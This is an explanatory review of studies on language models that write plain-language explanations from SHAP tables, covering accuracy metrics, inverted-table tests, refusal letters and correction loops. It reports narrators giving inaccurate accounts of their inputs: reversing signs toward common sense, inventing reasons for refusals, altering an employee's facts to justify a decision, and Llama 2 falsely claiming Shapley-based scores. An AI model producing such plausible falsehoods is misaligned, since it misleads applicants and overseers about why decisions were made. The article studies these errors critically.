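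In each pair below, the first entry comes from the SHAP table and the second from the text. Positive SHAP values move the prediction toward a pass.

| Feature | SHAP value | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | +0.12 | 1 / 1 | + / + | 0 / 0 |
| Absences | −0.08 | 2 / 3 | − / − | 14 / not given |
| Weekly study hours | +0.05 | 3 / 2 | + / + | 6 / 8 |
| Family support | +0.03 | 4 / 4 | + / − | no / no |

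Three of the four signs match, so sign accuracy is 75%. Value accuracy is 67% because two of the three values in the text match. The text doesn't give the number of absences, so that value isn't counted. Rank accuracy is 50% because the narrator swapped two features, which puts both in the wrong place. A low rank accuracy can therefore come from very few mistakes. For example, moving the last feature to the front would put all four out of place and score 0%.

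*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the same three scores but counts an omitted value as correct, which would raise the value accuracy here to 75%. Under that rule, a narrator that gave no values would score 100% on value accuracy.

### How reliable is the extractor?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used GPT-4o as the extractor and tested it on both faulty and correct narratives. They produced 60 faulty narratives by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before giving the narrator the table, and the extractor found at least one rank or sign error in each. For correct narratives, they used 60 written by members of the research team. The extractor flagged 8 of these, but 7 turned out to contain real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so it wrongly flagged 1 of the 53 correct narratives.

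The 60 faulty narratives were fairly easy to catch. A shuffle moves at least two SHAP values, so most of these texts probably contained several errors, and the extractor only had to find one. The result does not show how often it would miss a single wrong sign. In a later, more informative check, Van den Bulck and colleagues compared 100 narratives by hand with a newer extractor's output and found 94 extractions fully correct. Only one of the six errors involved a sign.

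Ranks are harder to extract because they depend on wording. The extractor usually follows the order in which the text mentions the features, but He and Martens describe a narrative that covered four features in the right order but introduced the last one with "most critically". The extractor moved that feature to second place, a fair reading of a badly worded text. Words like "slightly", "minor" and "marginally" are even harder to rank because it is unclear which is strongest.

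He and Martens had five language models extract information from the same 100 narratives. In one set of runs, measured rank accuracy ranged from 85% to 91% depending on the model, while sign accuracy ranged only from 94% to 96%. Signs are therefore a better basis for conclusions. They also matter more to readers, because a reason that points the wrong way is a worse error than two reasons in the wrong order.

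### Results on ordinary tables

The main experiment used three datasets: German Credit, the football data on Man of the Match awards, and records of students who passed or failed. For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest and picked 20 cases, so each narrator wrote 60 narratives, with four features covered in each. They ran the experiment four times because language models can vary their output even on the setting meant to prevent this. The table shows each narrator's lowest average across the four runs.

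| Writer | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Mistral Large | 83.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| Research team | 93.6% | 97.1% | 93.3% |

The human writers followed the same instructions, except that they were told to avoid exact figures, which may have lowered their value accuracy somewhat. They were better than the language models at keeping the features in order, but no better at getting the signs right. Their texts presumably stayed the same across the four runs, but their rank accuracy varied between 93.6% and 96.6%, so the extractor alone can produce a difference of three points.

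With a short prompt that contained the same data but less guidance about ranks and signs, rank accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points and sign accuracy by 6 to 19 points.

On these figures, a language model with a careful prompt reports a SHAP table about as faithfully as a researcher does. (Newer narrators vary more. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, average sign accuracy ranged from 71% for a small model to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.) But the tables in this experiment mostly matched common sense, for example that goals help a football team win the award and that failed classes hurt a student's chances.

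### Inverting the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then gave the same narrators tables that made no sense. They reversed the order of the four features, so that the least important one received the largest SHAP value, and they gave every feature the opposite sign. The feature values, averages and descriptions stayed as they were. For the invented student, the change would look like this:

| Rank | Original table | Inverted table |
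|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past failures (0): +0.12 | Family support (no): −0.12 |
| 2 | Absences (14): −0.08 | Weekly study hours (6): −0.08 |
| 3 | Weekly study hours (6): +0.05 | Absences (14): +0.05 |
| 4 | Family support (no): +0.03 | Past failures (0): −0.03 |

A faithful narrator would now have to write that 14 absences helped the student and a clean record hurt them. The paper's example is a table in which scoring five goals lowers a team's chance of the award.

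The researchers compared the narratives with the original tables, which the narrators had not seen. A narrator reporting the inverted table perfectly would get every sign wrong relative to the original and score 0%. Allowing for the usual errors, they expected about 4%.

| Narrator | Features with their original rank | Features with their original sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–4% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5–6% | 31% |
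| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–3% | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 2–4% | 15–18% |

The narrators followed the false order almost completely and still reported the feature values correctly. But they described between 15% and 31% of the features with the sign from the original table, the opposite of the sign in the prompt. They took most of the inverted signs from the table in the prompt, but their error rate on signs was several times higher when that table was absurd.

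The researchers also measured how closely each narrative resembled a human-written one about the same case. They used embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so a program can compare meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.92 to 0.93 for the ordinary narratives. Inverting the tables lowered it by at most 0.012. The texts still mentioned the same features and themes, so a check for general similarity barely detected that most of the reasons now gave the wrong direction for a feature's effect.

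### Why the original signs came back

The researchers suggest that a narrator's general knowledge can override the table. When prompted to explain something unreasonable, the narrator may depart from the task to make the story more plausible. The researchers relate this to earlier findings that language models sometimes rely on what they learned in training rather than on a text that contradicts it.

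Their evidence comes from the student data. They pooled 320 narratives written from inverted tables and counted how often each feature's sign was changed back. The rate was highest for the number of past failures. This fits their explanation, because it is hard to explain why failing more classes would help a student pass. It is easier to explain how going out often or missing classes could either help or hurt.

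The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. The narrator usually changed a sign to the intuitive one, for example by describing frequent going out as bad for grades. But the researchers note that a feature's original sign depends strongly on whether its value is above or below average. If the original signs were mostly intuitive, changing an inverted sign would usually restore an intuitive one, even if the narrator changed signs at random. The difference between features doesn't have this problem.

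*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of question answering and code generation, also found that models resisted false information more on topics where they were confident, such as world capitals, than on those where they were less certain, such as Olympic winners. A narrator's confidence that failed classes are bad for grades is probably similar to its confidence about capitals.

Part of the effect may have another explanation. Inverting the SHAP values doesn't change the predicted outcome, so the invented student is still expected to pass, even though three of the four features now count against passing. A narrator might change signs to make the reasons fit the outcome, whether or not the individual reasons were odd.

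Van den Bulck and colleagues found both kinds of error in unaltered tables. In their German Credit predictor, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history each counted in the applicant's favour, although they sound bad. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. In a Saudi dataset on staff turnover, having one to five years of experience was favourable in every case, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

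The other kind appeared in their student data. In a third of the cases, the top three features all pushed toward passing, even though the student had been assigned to remedial classes. Texts from two of the narrators gave made-up risks as reasons for the decision, and the texts for some students with no failed classes stated that they had "faced challenges in the past".

He and Martens also report a case from real student data. In the table, a lack of family support raised the chance of passing, but the narrator described it as a drawback, as in the invented narrative above.

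The extractor may also have contributed to the measured effect, because it is a language model too and might "correct" an odd sentence while reading it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this kind of failure in language models that grade answers against a reference that conflicts with their own knowledge. The risk is lower for the extractor, since it only records what a text claims. But the 60 out of 60 result does not rule the problem out, because it counted whole narratives and not individual signs.

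### Does an odd input always cause more errors?

Recent experiments outside explainable AI suggest that the effect depends on the task. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked nine open-weight models to turn short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, and others contained false facts made by replacing names, places or dates with others of the same type. Another language model rated how faithful each text was to its list, from 1 to 5. Texts based on the false lists scored only 0.05 points lower on average.

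The largest models were almost equally faithful to lists that they themselves classified as true (4.94) and as false (4.92). So failure to recognize false inputs does not seem to explain the result, although the models often could not tell that an input was false because many of the facts were obscure ones about Czech and Slovak life. In one of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout received a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote the correct year, 1620.

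Kochelka and colleagues also show that the choice of judge can easily distort the measurement. When a different model judged the same texts, the penalty for false inputs was 0.18, between three and four times as large, but that judge agreed less well with human raters. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found a much bigger effect than this, but they relied on a single extractor, so their exact percentages should be read with some caution.

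Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, found that the effect of contradicting well-known facts depends on the difficulty of the task. They altered such facts in a football database and gave language models 214 matched questions, once with the true tables and once with the altered ones. The alterations did not change GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy on questions that required reading a single row, but lowered it by 10 points when the model had to combine tables and by 19 points when it also had to compare or order records. Wang and Liu read the answers that changed and found that many of the explanations had begun to appeal to real-world knowledge.

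A narrator has to copy a feature's sign from the SHAP table and also say why the feature might have had that effect. Copying only requires reading a row, so these results would predict few errors from odd tables if the narrator did nothing else. But when the sign is absurd, the narrator has to invent a reason or change the sign. This would explain why narrators struggle more than models that only restate facts. Running the inverted tables with and without the request for reasons would test this directly.

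### Why sensible tables are an easy test

If a SHAP table agrees with common sense, a narrator can guess the signs correctly from the feature names and values alone. High sign accuracy on such tables therefore doesn't show whether the narrator read the signs or guessed them.

Suppose that 90% of the signs in a set of tables match common sense. A narrator that ignored the SHAP values and always followed common sense would score 90%. A second narrator might copy every sensible sign correctly but reverse 30% of the odd ones. Out of every 100 signs, it would get all 90 sensible ones and 7 of the 10 odd ones right, for a score of 97%. That score is within the range that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured on ordinary tables, even though the narrator would get nearly a third of the odd signs wrong.

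These numbers are only illustrative, and the inverted tables are an extreme test because real tables rarely have every sign reversed at once. The 15% to 31% range is therefore not an estimate of how often narrators misreport a single odd feature in an otherwise sensible table. The German Credit results come closer to such an estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described the three surprising values correctly 80% to 94% of the time, while their overall sign accuracy on the dataset was 98% and 93%. The better narrators mostly follow the table even when its values are surprising, but their overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they describe those values.

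Explanations are often most useful in the odd cases. A lender that learns its predictor counts a "critical" credit history in an applicant's favour has a reason to check the data and perhaps replace the predictor. If the narrator instead writes that the credit history counted against the applicant, the lender has no reason to look further, and the applicant might spend a year repairing a history that had helped them.

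An odd entry can come from a faulty table or from a predictor that really does behave strangely, and the narrator cannot distinguish the two. Either way, the reader gets a sensible explanation with no sign that anything was unusual.

### Why perplexity did not catch the invented reasons

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to check the reasons that narrators add, such as regular study building understanding, with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* words or word pieces, it is

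$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 90 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 90 equally likely words. The researchers hoped that unreasonable claims would be more surprising to a language model and so have a higher perplexity.

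This worked in a first test, in which 47 reasons that the extractor had found in narratives were rewritten by hand to make them unreasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell for the other five. The largest drop was for a sentence about an active social life, which could arguably either help or harm a student's grades.

Perplexity then failed on the narratives from inverted tables. If it detected bad reasons, it should have risen for all four narrators. Measured with Llama 3 8B, average perplexity fell in every run for Llama 3 70B (by 12 to 18 points) and Mistral Large (by 4 to 16), from ordinary levels of about 75 to 95. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose in some runs and fell in others. A second measuring model gave similar results.

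The researchers think this happened because narrators come up with reasons that sound plausible, whereas the hand-made test used the opposite of sensible reasons. A narrator told that long study hours lowered the chance of passing might write that the student is probably struggling with the material. That sentence is ordinary English, so there is no reason for a language model to give it a high perplexity. Perplexity also depends on spelling and unusual phrasing, which have nothing to do with whether a reason makes sense.

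He and Martens repeated the approach in a pilot, found negligible differences that they could not interpret, and left it out of their evaluation. Even a perfect measure of plausibility would be unsuitable for checking the text against the SHAP values. A narrator that replaces an odd sign with a sensible one makes its reasons more plausible, so it would score better for misreporting the table.

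## Do newer language models still misstate the SHAP values, and can automatic checks stop them?

Newer language models still misstate SHAP values, but how often depends heavily on the model. The fullest recent evidence comes from the study that produced the loan letter, in which Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models write to people who had received an unfavourable decision. This task is harder than the 2024 test, which covered both good and bad outcomes, because many refused applicants have features that counted in their favour. The language model has to report these features in a letter about why the application failed.

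### Four hundred refusals

Besides German Credit, the researchers used records of Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. For each dataset, they trained a random forest to estimate the risk of a bad outcome, such as an employee leaving or a student failing the year, and treated every risk above a cut-off as a refusal. A refusal meant that the employee missed a promotion, the student had to take remedial classes, or the law school turned the applicant away. Each narrator wrote explanations for about 100 refusals per dataset.

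| Narrator | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% | $7.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% | $4.00 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% | $0.75 |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% | $0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% | $0.30 |

Each letter covers three features, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's sign accuracy of 98.6% means that about one in 24 of its letters gives a wrong direction, assuming no letter contains more than one such error. On the same assumption, about one in six of GPT-4.1's letters does. GPT-4o mini averages almost one wrong direction per letter.

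None of the five models was a leading one when the researchers generated the letters in late October 2026. They used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to check their paper's grammar but did not test it as a narrator. The results therefore cover only mid-range and small models, and the strongest ones may do better. But newer models are not always more accurate. Ministral 14B made about four times as many sign errors as GPT-4.1, which is older.

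He and Martens tested somewhat stronger models on five datasets, including the three from the 2024 test, and asked for four features per narrative. In first drafts, sign accuracy was 98.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 98.0% for GPT-5 and 96.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 98.3% in 2024. The datasets and extractors differ between the two studies, so a gap of a point or two means little, but the results show no clear improvement in first drafts.

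Van den Bulck and colleagues observe that faithfulness rises with price and worry that poorer institutions will send out worse explanations. Low prices make this less of a concern. A 250-word letter is perhaps 350 tokens (words or word pieces), which costs about a quarter of a cent with even the most expensive narrator, plus a similar amount for reading the prompt. Privacy is a better reason to choose a small model, because a lender can run one on its own computers instead of sending applicants' data to another company.

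### Plausible falsehoods

The researchers call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP table a *plausible falsehood*. Usually the narrator presents a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal, which accounts for 86% of all sign errors. The two small narrators did this with 51% to 59% of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%.

The researchers read the faulty letters and found two ways this happens. In one, the model follows a common expectation instead of the table. For example, GPT-4o mini described the Saudi employees' one to five years of experience as a drawback. It made the same kind of error with ranks in German Credit, where it put the checking account first whatever its place in the table, apparently because lenders are supposed to care about it most.

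In the other case, nothing in the table supports the refusal, and the narrator makes up a reason. This happened in the letters to students whose top three features all pointed toward passing.

These student cases make sense because SHAP values are relative to the average score, while the decision depends on the cut-off. The researchers set the student cut-off at only 10% to get enough cases. Suppose the average predicted risk of failing is 20% and a student scores 12%. The student's main features will mostly have negative SHAP values because they lowered the predicted risk, but 12% is still above the cut-off, so the student is assigned to remedial classes.

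An honest letter would explain that the student's record was better than average and that the school had set a very low cut-off. The narrator could have written this, because the prompt contained the cut-off. But the prompt also asked why the student had to take the classes and which features mattered most, which invites the narrator to look for faults in the student. With a more typical cut-off, fewer refused students would probably have three favourable top features, so the error rates here may be higher than a school or lender would see in practice.

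GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. Some Saudi employees had received job offers from other companies, but it wrote in their letters that they "have had limited external offers", and that this "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". It had replaced the employee's value with the most common value among the approved employees and written a reason to match. The researchers regard this as bending the facts to justify the decision. It may also begin as a copying mistake, because the prompt lists the approved group's figures next to the employee's.

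### Errors that fall more heavily on women and younger employees

A narrator can apply the same rule to everyone and still give some groups worse explanations. In the Saudi sample, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. Suppose that experience is always the top feature for these employees, and that GPT-4o mini reverses the sign of the SHAP value for one to five years of experience 95% of the time but makes no other mistakes. It would then get the direction of the top feature right for about 50% of the women and 75% of the men.

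The measured figures were 37% and 70%, so this one error could explain most of the gap. Age showed the same pattern. Among employees aged 21 to 30, 69% had one to five years of experience, compared with 16% of older employees. GPT-4o mini got the top feature's direction right for 34% of the younger group and 67% of the older group.

The researchers tested whether age itself caused the narrator's errors by relabelling the younger employees as older and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Accuracy changed little, from 34% to 32%. The experience value was causing the errors, so hiding people's ages would not have prevented them.

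The study lists 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, all in the letters of the three weaker narrators. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had none, mainly because they made few mistakes. The researchers attribute the differences to plausible falsehoods, but they list the cause of six as unclear. They also corrected for multiple testing separately within each combination of dataset, narrator and attribute, so a few of the isolated differences may be due to chance.

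The result for work experience is much more reliable, because both the relabelling test and the text of the letters support it. The differences did not always disadvantage women or younger applicants. When GPT-4o mini wasn't given the applicants' ages, it ranked features less accurately for German Credit applicants aged 30 and over (64%) than for younger ones (86%).

### When the narrator knows a person's sex, race or health

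The random forests never received protected attributes, the personal characteristics such as sex and race that a lender or employer should not use. The narrator's prompt may still contain them if it includes the person's full profile. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore wrote each prompt in several versions, with the attributes included, left out or swapped for another group's. Swapping them hardly changed the accuracy of the signs, but it changed what the letters covered and how they sounded.

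Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the most faithful explanations, sometimes wrote to law school applicants that gender and race had played no part in the decision. When it was given the applicant's race, it included this disclaimer for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10%, so the race label caused the higher rate.

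The disclaimer is true, but it takes up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the narrator was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not. The researchers conclude that non-white applicants got less explanation.

The loss is smaller than it looks in percentages. The law school predictor had only six features, which leaves three outside the SHAP table, so the average letter went from mentioning about 0.8 of these features to 0.4. The narrator had no SHAP values for them, so the disclaimer partly displaced unsupported remarks like the one the loan letter made about loan size. It is still hard to defend a narrator whose letters to one group include the discrimination disclaimer three times as often as its letters to another.

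GPT-4o mini made a more harmful error about the students' health. It mentioned health in 28% of letters to students in poor health and 2% of letters to the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictor had not used it. Those letters misdescribed the predictor itself, not only the SHAP table. When the researchers labeled healthy students as having "bad health", the share of letters mentioning health rose from 2% to 44%.

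They also measured tone by counting positive and negative words, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1's letters to girls averaged 0.44 and its letters to boys 0.37. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their letters' average to 0.36. The difference is consistent but small, and the word list was made for product reviews, so it's unclear whether a student would notice.

Leaving the attributes out removed most of these differences in content and tone. It did not fix the wrong signs, and it made GPT-4o mini less accurate in another way. The narrator stated the wrong value for 20 of 38 Saudi employees with outside job offers when it did not see the attributes, compared with 6 when it did. The researchers cannot fully explain this.

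The groups differed significantly in every setup except the one that combined the two most expensive narrators with prompts that left the attributes out. With 100 cases per dataset, smaller differences could still have gone undetected.

### Sending the text back for correction

He and Martens built a loop in which the narrator receives the errors found by the extraction test and rewrites the text to fix them. In the main versions, the loop stops when the test finds no more errors or after two rewrites.

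The researchers started with 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, choosing the worst of four sets so that there would be errors to correct. By Claude Sonnet 4.5's count, about 30 narratives contained an error. The researchers compared different kinds of feedback. The simplest lists the errors without giving the correct values, for example that the value given for savings is wrong. A critic adds instructions for correcting each error. In one version fixed code writes these instructions, and in another a language model condenses them. A further version adds a second language model that edits for flow.

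The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still had errors after two rewrites, with the same model in every role.

| Model | Error list only | Critic written in code | Language-model critic | Language-model critic and style editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 8 | 47 |
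| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 13 | 28 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with the simple list. The SHAP table was still in its prompt, so it could look up the right answers. Weaker models often failed to do this, and 10 of DeepSeek's 14 remaining failures came from feedback that did not state what to change. Across all five models, the critic written in code left 42 faulty narratives and the language-model critic left 44, so this step does not need a language model, and code is cheaper.

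The style editor undid much of the improvement. It suggested grouping all the favourable features together, which reads better but breaks the order of importance. It could also recommend reversing the stated direction of a feature's effect to fit common sense, which would make a correct statement false. An organisation that edits its letters for style after checking them runs the same risk, so the check should come last.

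The loop works well for signs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simple list, sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%. Most of the remaining errors across the experiments concerned ranks, and some were just vague wording that the extractor had misread. The simple list helped here too, because it let Claude add phrases like "second most impactful factor", which are clearer for an extractor and probably for a person.

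The researchers' measurement has a weakness because the same extractor decides when to stop and produces the final score. If it misses an error, the loop ends and the narrative counts as correct. The researchers left such misses out of their study because the 2024 validation had found none. But that validation did not show how often the extractor misses a single error, and a faulty narrative is likely to have just one left after two rewrites.

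Using several extractors helps only in some cases. When five models voted on each reading, the number of faulty narratives fell from 3 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simple list. For DeepSeek with the language-model critic, the number rose from 5 to 9 because weaker models outvoted a good extractor. In a run with up to nine rewrites, most models improved little after the second.

Longer explanations are harder to repair. When the explanations covered eight features instead of four and the critic was written in code, GPT-5's rank accuracy was only 83% after two rewrites, although its sign accuracy was 99%.

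He and Martens did not test the two small narrators that made the most plausible falsehoods in the study of refusals, so we don't know how well the loop would correct those falsehoods. One of their cases suggests that some would remain. A DeepSeek narrative about a student still matched common sense instead of the table after two rewrites, even when the critic supplied instructions.

### Language models as graders

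Some systems skip the extraction and use a language model to check whether the text matches the table. The grader in Zytek and colleagues' Explingo works this way. If a narrative's grade is too low, the user can see the ordinary SHAP chart instead.

They tested the grader on 50 narratives that people had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An early version regularly missed plausible errors in which the numbers were right but the directions were wrong. After they added explicit instructions about such errors, the grader agreed with the human marks on 96% of the narratives and caught 15 of the 16 faulty ones. But they had adjusted the prompt on these same 50 narratives until the agreement was high enough, so the grader would probably agree with people less often on new ones.

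On new narratives, the grader made mistakes. In one set about computer files, it gave every narrative the lowest accuracy grade. The researchers suspect that phrases like "the larger file size" caused this, because the grader had no averages to check them against.

In another case, the table listed the absence of odour and a broad gill as raising the chance that a mushroom was poisonous. The narrative reported this correctly, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o graded the statement cautiously because the subject is dangerous. The grader may instead have marked it wrong because it was surprising. One of the researchers' sample narratives for the same dataset presents both features as signs that a mushroom is *less* likely to be poisonous.

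If so, graders can have the same fault as narrators. A grader that relies on common sense will reject a faithful report of an odd SHAP value and accept a plausible but false one. One mushroom example is not enough to establish this, but it is a reason to test graders on tables with odd SHAP values before relying on them. Falling back on the chart at least limits the damage, since the chart still shows the odd value.

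Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, tested graders on more text. They used three open models, small enough for an organisation to run itself, to explain the output of five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. When the researchers checked the texts by hand, they found errors in 22% to 41% of them, depending on the model. These rates are not comparable with the sign accuracies above, because a single mistake or omission anywhere failed a text.

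Each model also graded the others' work. The best grader was Qwen3 30B, which had been the worst writer. It judged 95.2% of the 940 texts by GPT-OSS 20B correctly. The published scores imply that it accepted about 27 of the 209 faulty texts, or roughly one in eight, and rejected about 18 good ones. Keeping only the texts it accepted would cut the error rate from 22% to about 4%. DeepSeek-R1 14B accepted so many faulty texts that the researchers stopped using it as a grader.

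Language models seem to be particularly weak at checking numbers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that they agree with people about the broad qualities of a text but are less reliable at verifying figures. This favours the correction loop's approach, in which a language model only reads the text and code compares the figures.

*DISSOLVR* (2026) tests the narrator by replacing the predictor. It compares narratives about a trained model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve with narratives about a version that had random settings and had learned nothing. The two sets had little in common, which shows that the narrator was using the SHAP values and not just repeating general chemistry knowledge. The paper also describes the narrator as strictly faithful, but that does not follow, because a narrative can depend on the SHAP values and still misstate them. GPT-4o mini's letters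 would presumably change with the SHAP table too, and more than a quarter of the signs it gave were wrong.

### Letting code write the facts

Templates avoid most of these problems but read stiffly, so some developers now use code for the facts and a language model for the rest.

In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) explain the output of a model that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Fixed code writes the passages about the most influential features, including their values and effects. A language model receives these passages, medical background and the patient's notes, and writes an explanation that ends with an overall interpretation for the doctor.

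The explanations covered 94% of the SHAP mass, the sum of the absolute SHAP values of the important features. A feature counts as covered if the text mentions it, so this figure doesn't measure whether the stated values and directions are correct. The invented student narrative in the previous section would score 100% because it names all four features, although it reverses one sign, gives one wrong value and omits another value. It would score 25% if the name, value and direction all had to be right, because only one feature meets that standard.

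By that stricter measure, *NEURON* scored 72%. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because the researchers compared the texts with recalculated SHAP values that differed slightly from the ones in the prompt. The 94% coverage score also leaves out some of the predictor's inputs. Besides ordinary measurements such as blood pressure, the predictor received 32 numbers that encode the patient's diagnoses but that a doctor couldn't interpret. An explanation could therefore score 100% without accounting for their influence.

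Supplying correct facts did not stop the language model from adding false ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that it still included outside information despite explicit rules against this. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed they were not. The researchers used another language model to judge the explanations' quality, and no clinicians have assessed them yet.

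Printing the code-generated sentences unchanged and keeping the language model's text separate would be safer, because it would let readers see which statements come from the SHAP table. The language model's text might still contradict those statements, so it would need checking as well.

### A check against the table is not a check against the predictor

All these repairs compare the text with the SHAP table or other supplied evidence. He and Martens explicitly assume that the table describes the predictor correctly. When the table is wrong, a repair can make the text worse.

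In the small decision tree from earlier, for example, feature *x*₁ had the largest SHAP value but could not change the output in the case at hand. If a narrator put *x*₁ last, the code would find a rank error, and the critic's feedback would be to move it to the front. The rewritten text would get a perfect score but give the reader a worse idea of what decided the case.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues checked their SHAP values against the predictor using the infidelity score. But Selbæk and Hammer found that this score usually rated explanations they had deliberately scrambled as better than the originals, so a good score is weak evidence that the values match the predictor. The score also tests only the SHAP values, not the text the narrator writes from them.

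A lender can test some statements in a letter directly on the predictor. For example, the loan letter advised the applicant to request a term closer to 18 months. The lender could rerun the random forest with an 18-month loan and the monthly payments adjusted to match. If the predicted risk stayed above the 25% cut-off, following the advice would not have got the applicant the loan, even though the letter had scored 100% on signs, ranks and values.

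## Would the explanation read any differently without the SHAP values?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took only the order and direction of the loan letter's three reasons from the random forest's SHAP table. Everything else in the letter came from other parts of the prompt or from general knowledge. Without any SHAP values, Claude could still have written a fluent letter citing a long loan and a low balance as reasons.

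Language models will even claim that such guesses come from a SHAP-like method. *LLM-Select* (2024) includes a conversation in which Llama 2 is asked what its feature importance scores mean. It replied that they were based on Shapley values, and then that it had no data from which to calculate any.

### Energy forecasts with and without SHAP

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested how much the attributions add by leaving them out. Their models forecast a French household's electricity use for the coming week from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. Three were black boxes: XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another), a random forest and a neural network. The fourth was SARIMAX, a classical statistical model with readable coefficients.

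GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama 3 8B wrote 660 explanations under eight prompting strategies. For the black-box models, the prompt contained SHAP values, LIME weights or no attributions. Every prompt included the type of predictor, its typical error, the forecast and the feature values. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table covers the 594 explanations about the black-box models.

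| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant. The choice of language model to write the explanations mattered far more, with average scores of 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama 3. That choice accounted for about 50% of the variation in relevance to experts, compared with 2% for the attributions. Some of the gap between models may come from biased grading, since DeepSeek-R1 graded its own texts and GPT-4 graded those of a closely related model.

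The choice of prompt also affected grades more than the attributions did. Average grades ranged from 4.01 to 4.44 across the eight prompting strategies. The highest-scoring strategy merged seven drafts, but a plain instruction scored 4.35 with about a seventh of the tokens.

Explanations with and without SHAP values tied overall on relevance to lay readers, but the effect differed by narrator. SHAP values raised DeepSeek-R1's grade from 4.61 to 4.84, while Llama 3's fell from 4.15 to 4.01, a drop small enough to be chance. A stronger narrator may therefore benefit more from the attributions than the averages suggest.

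### Why the grades hardly changed

The grades barely depended on whether the narrator had any information about what drove the forecast. None of the four criteria measures faithfulness to the predictor, so these results do not show that the texts were equally faithful.

Accuracy comes closest, but the graders had instructions to check only the information in the prompt and not to penalise a text for omitting information the narrator never received. A narrator without SHAP values could get full marks by correctly copying the forecast, the error and the feature values. A narrator with SHAP values also had to report them correctly, so it had more chances to make mistakes.

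In a sample explanation from the study, the SHAP value for the time of year, mid-October, was about −8 kWh. The narrator wrote that the season lowered the forecast and that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating and cooling. If the value had been +8, it could just as easily have written that people start heating their homes in October. Without a SHAP value in the prompt, a narrator would have to pick one of these explanations, and a grader would have nothing to check it against.

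The SARIMAX results also suggest that information about the predictor does not raise a text's grade. The prompts for these texts contained the model's coefficients, which directly describe how it calculates a forecast, but the texts averaged 4.10, compared with 4.16 to 4.39 for the black boxes without attributions. The researchers suggest that such coefficients are hard to put into plain language.

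The evidence is also narrow. The 594 texts explain only nine forecasts, made by three predictors for the same three weeks. The researchers chose household energy partly because language models could draw on common knowledge about it, so a narrator needed SHAP values less than usual. The result might differ for a predictor with unfamiliar features or surprising behaviour.

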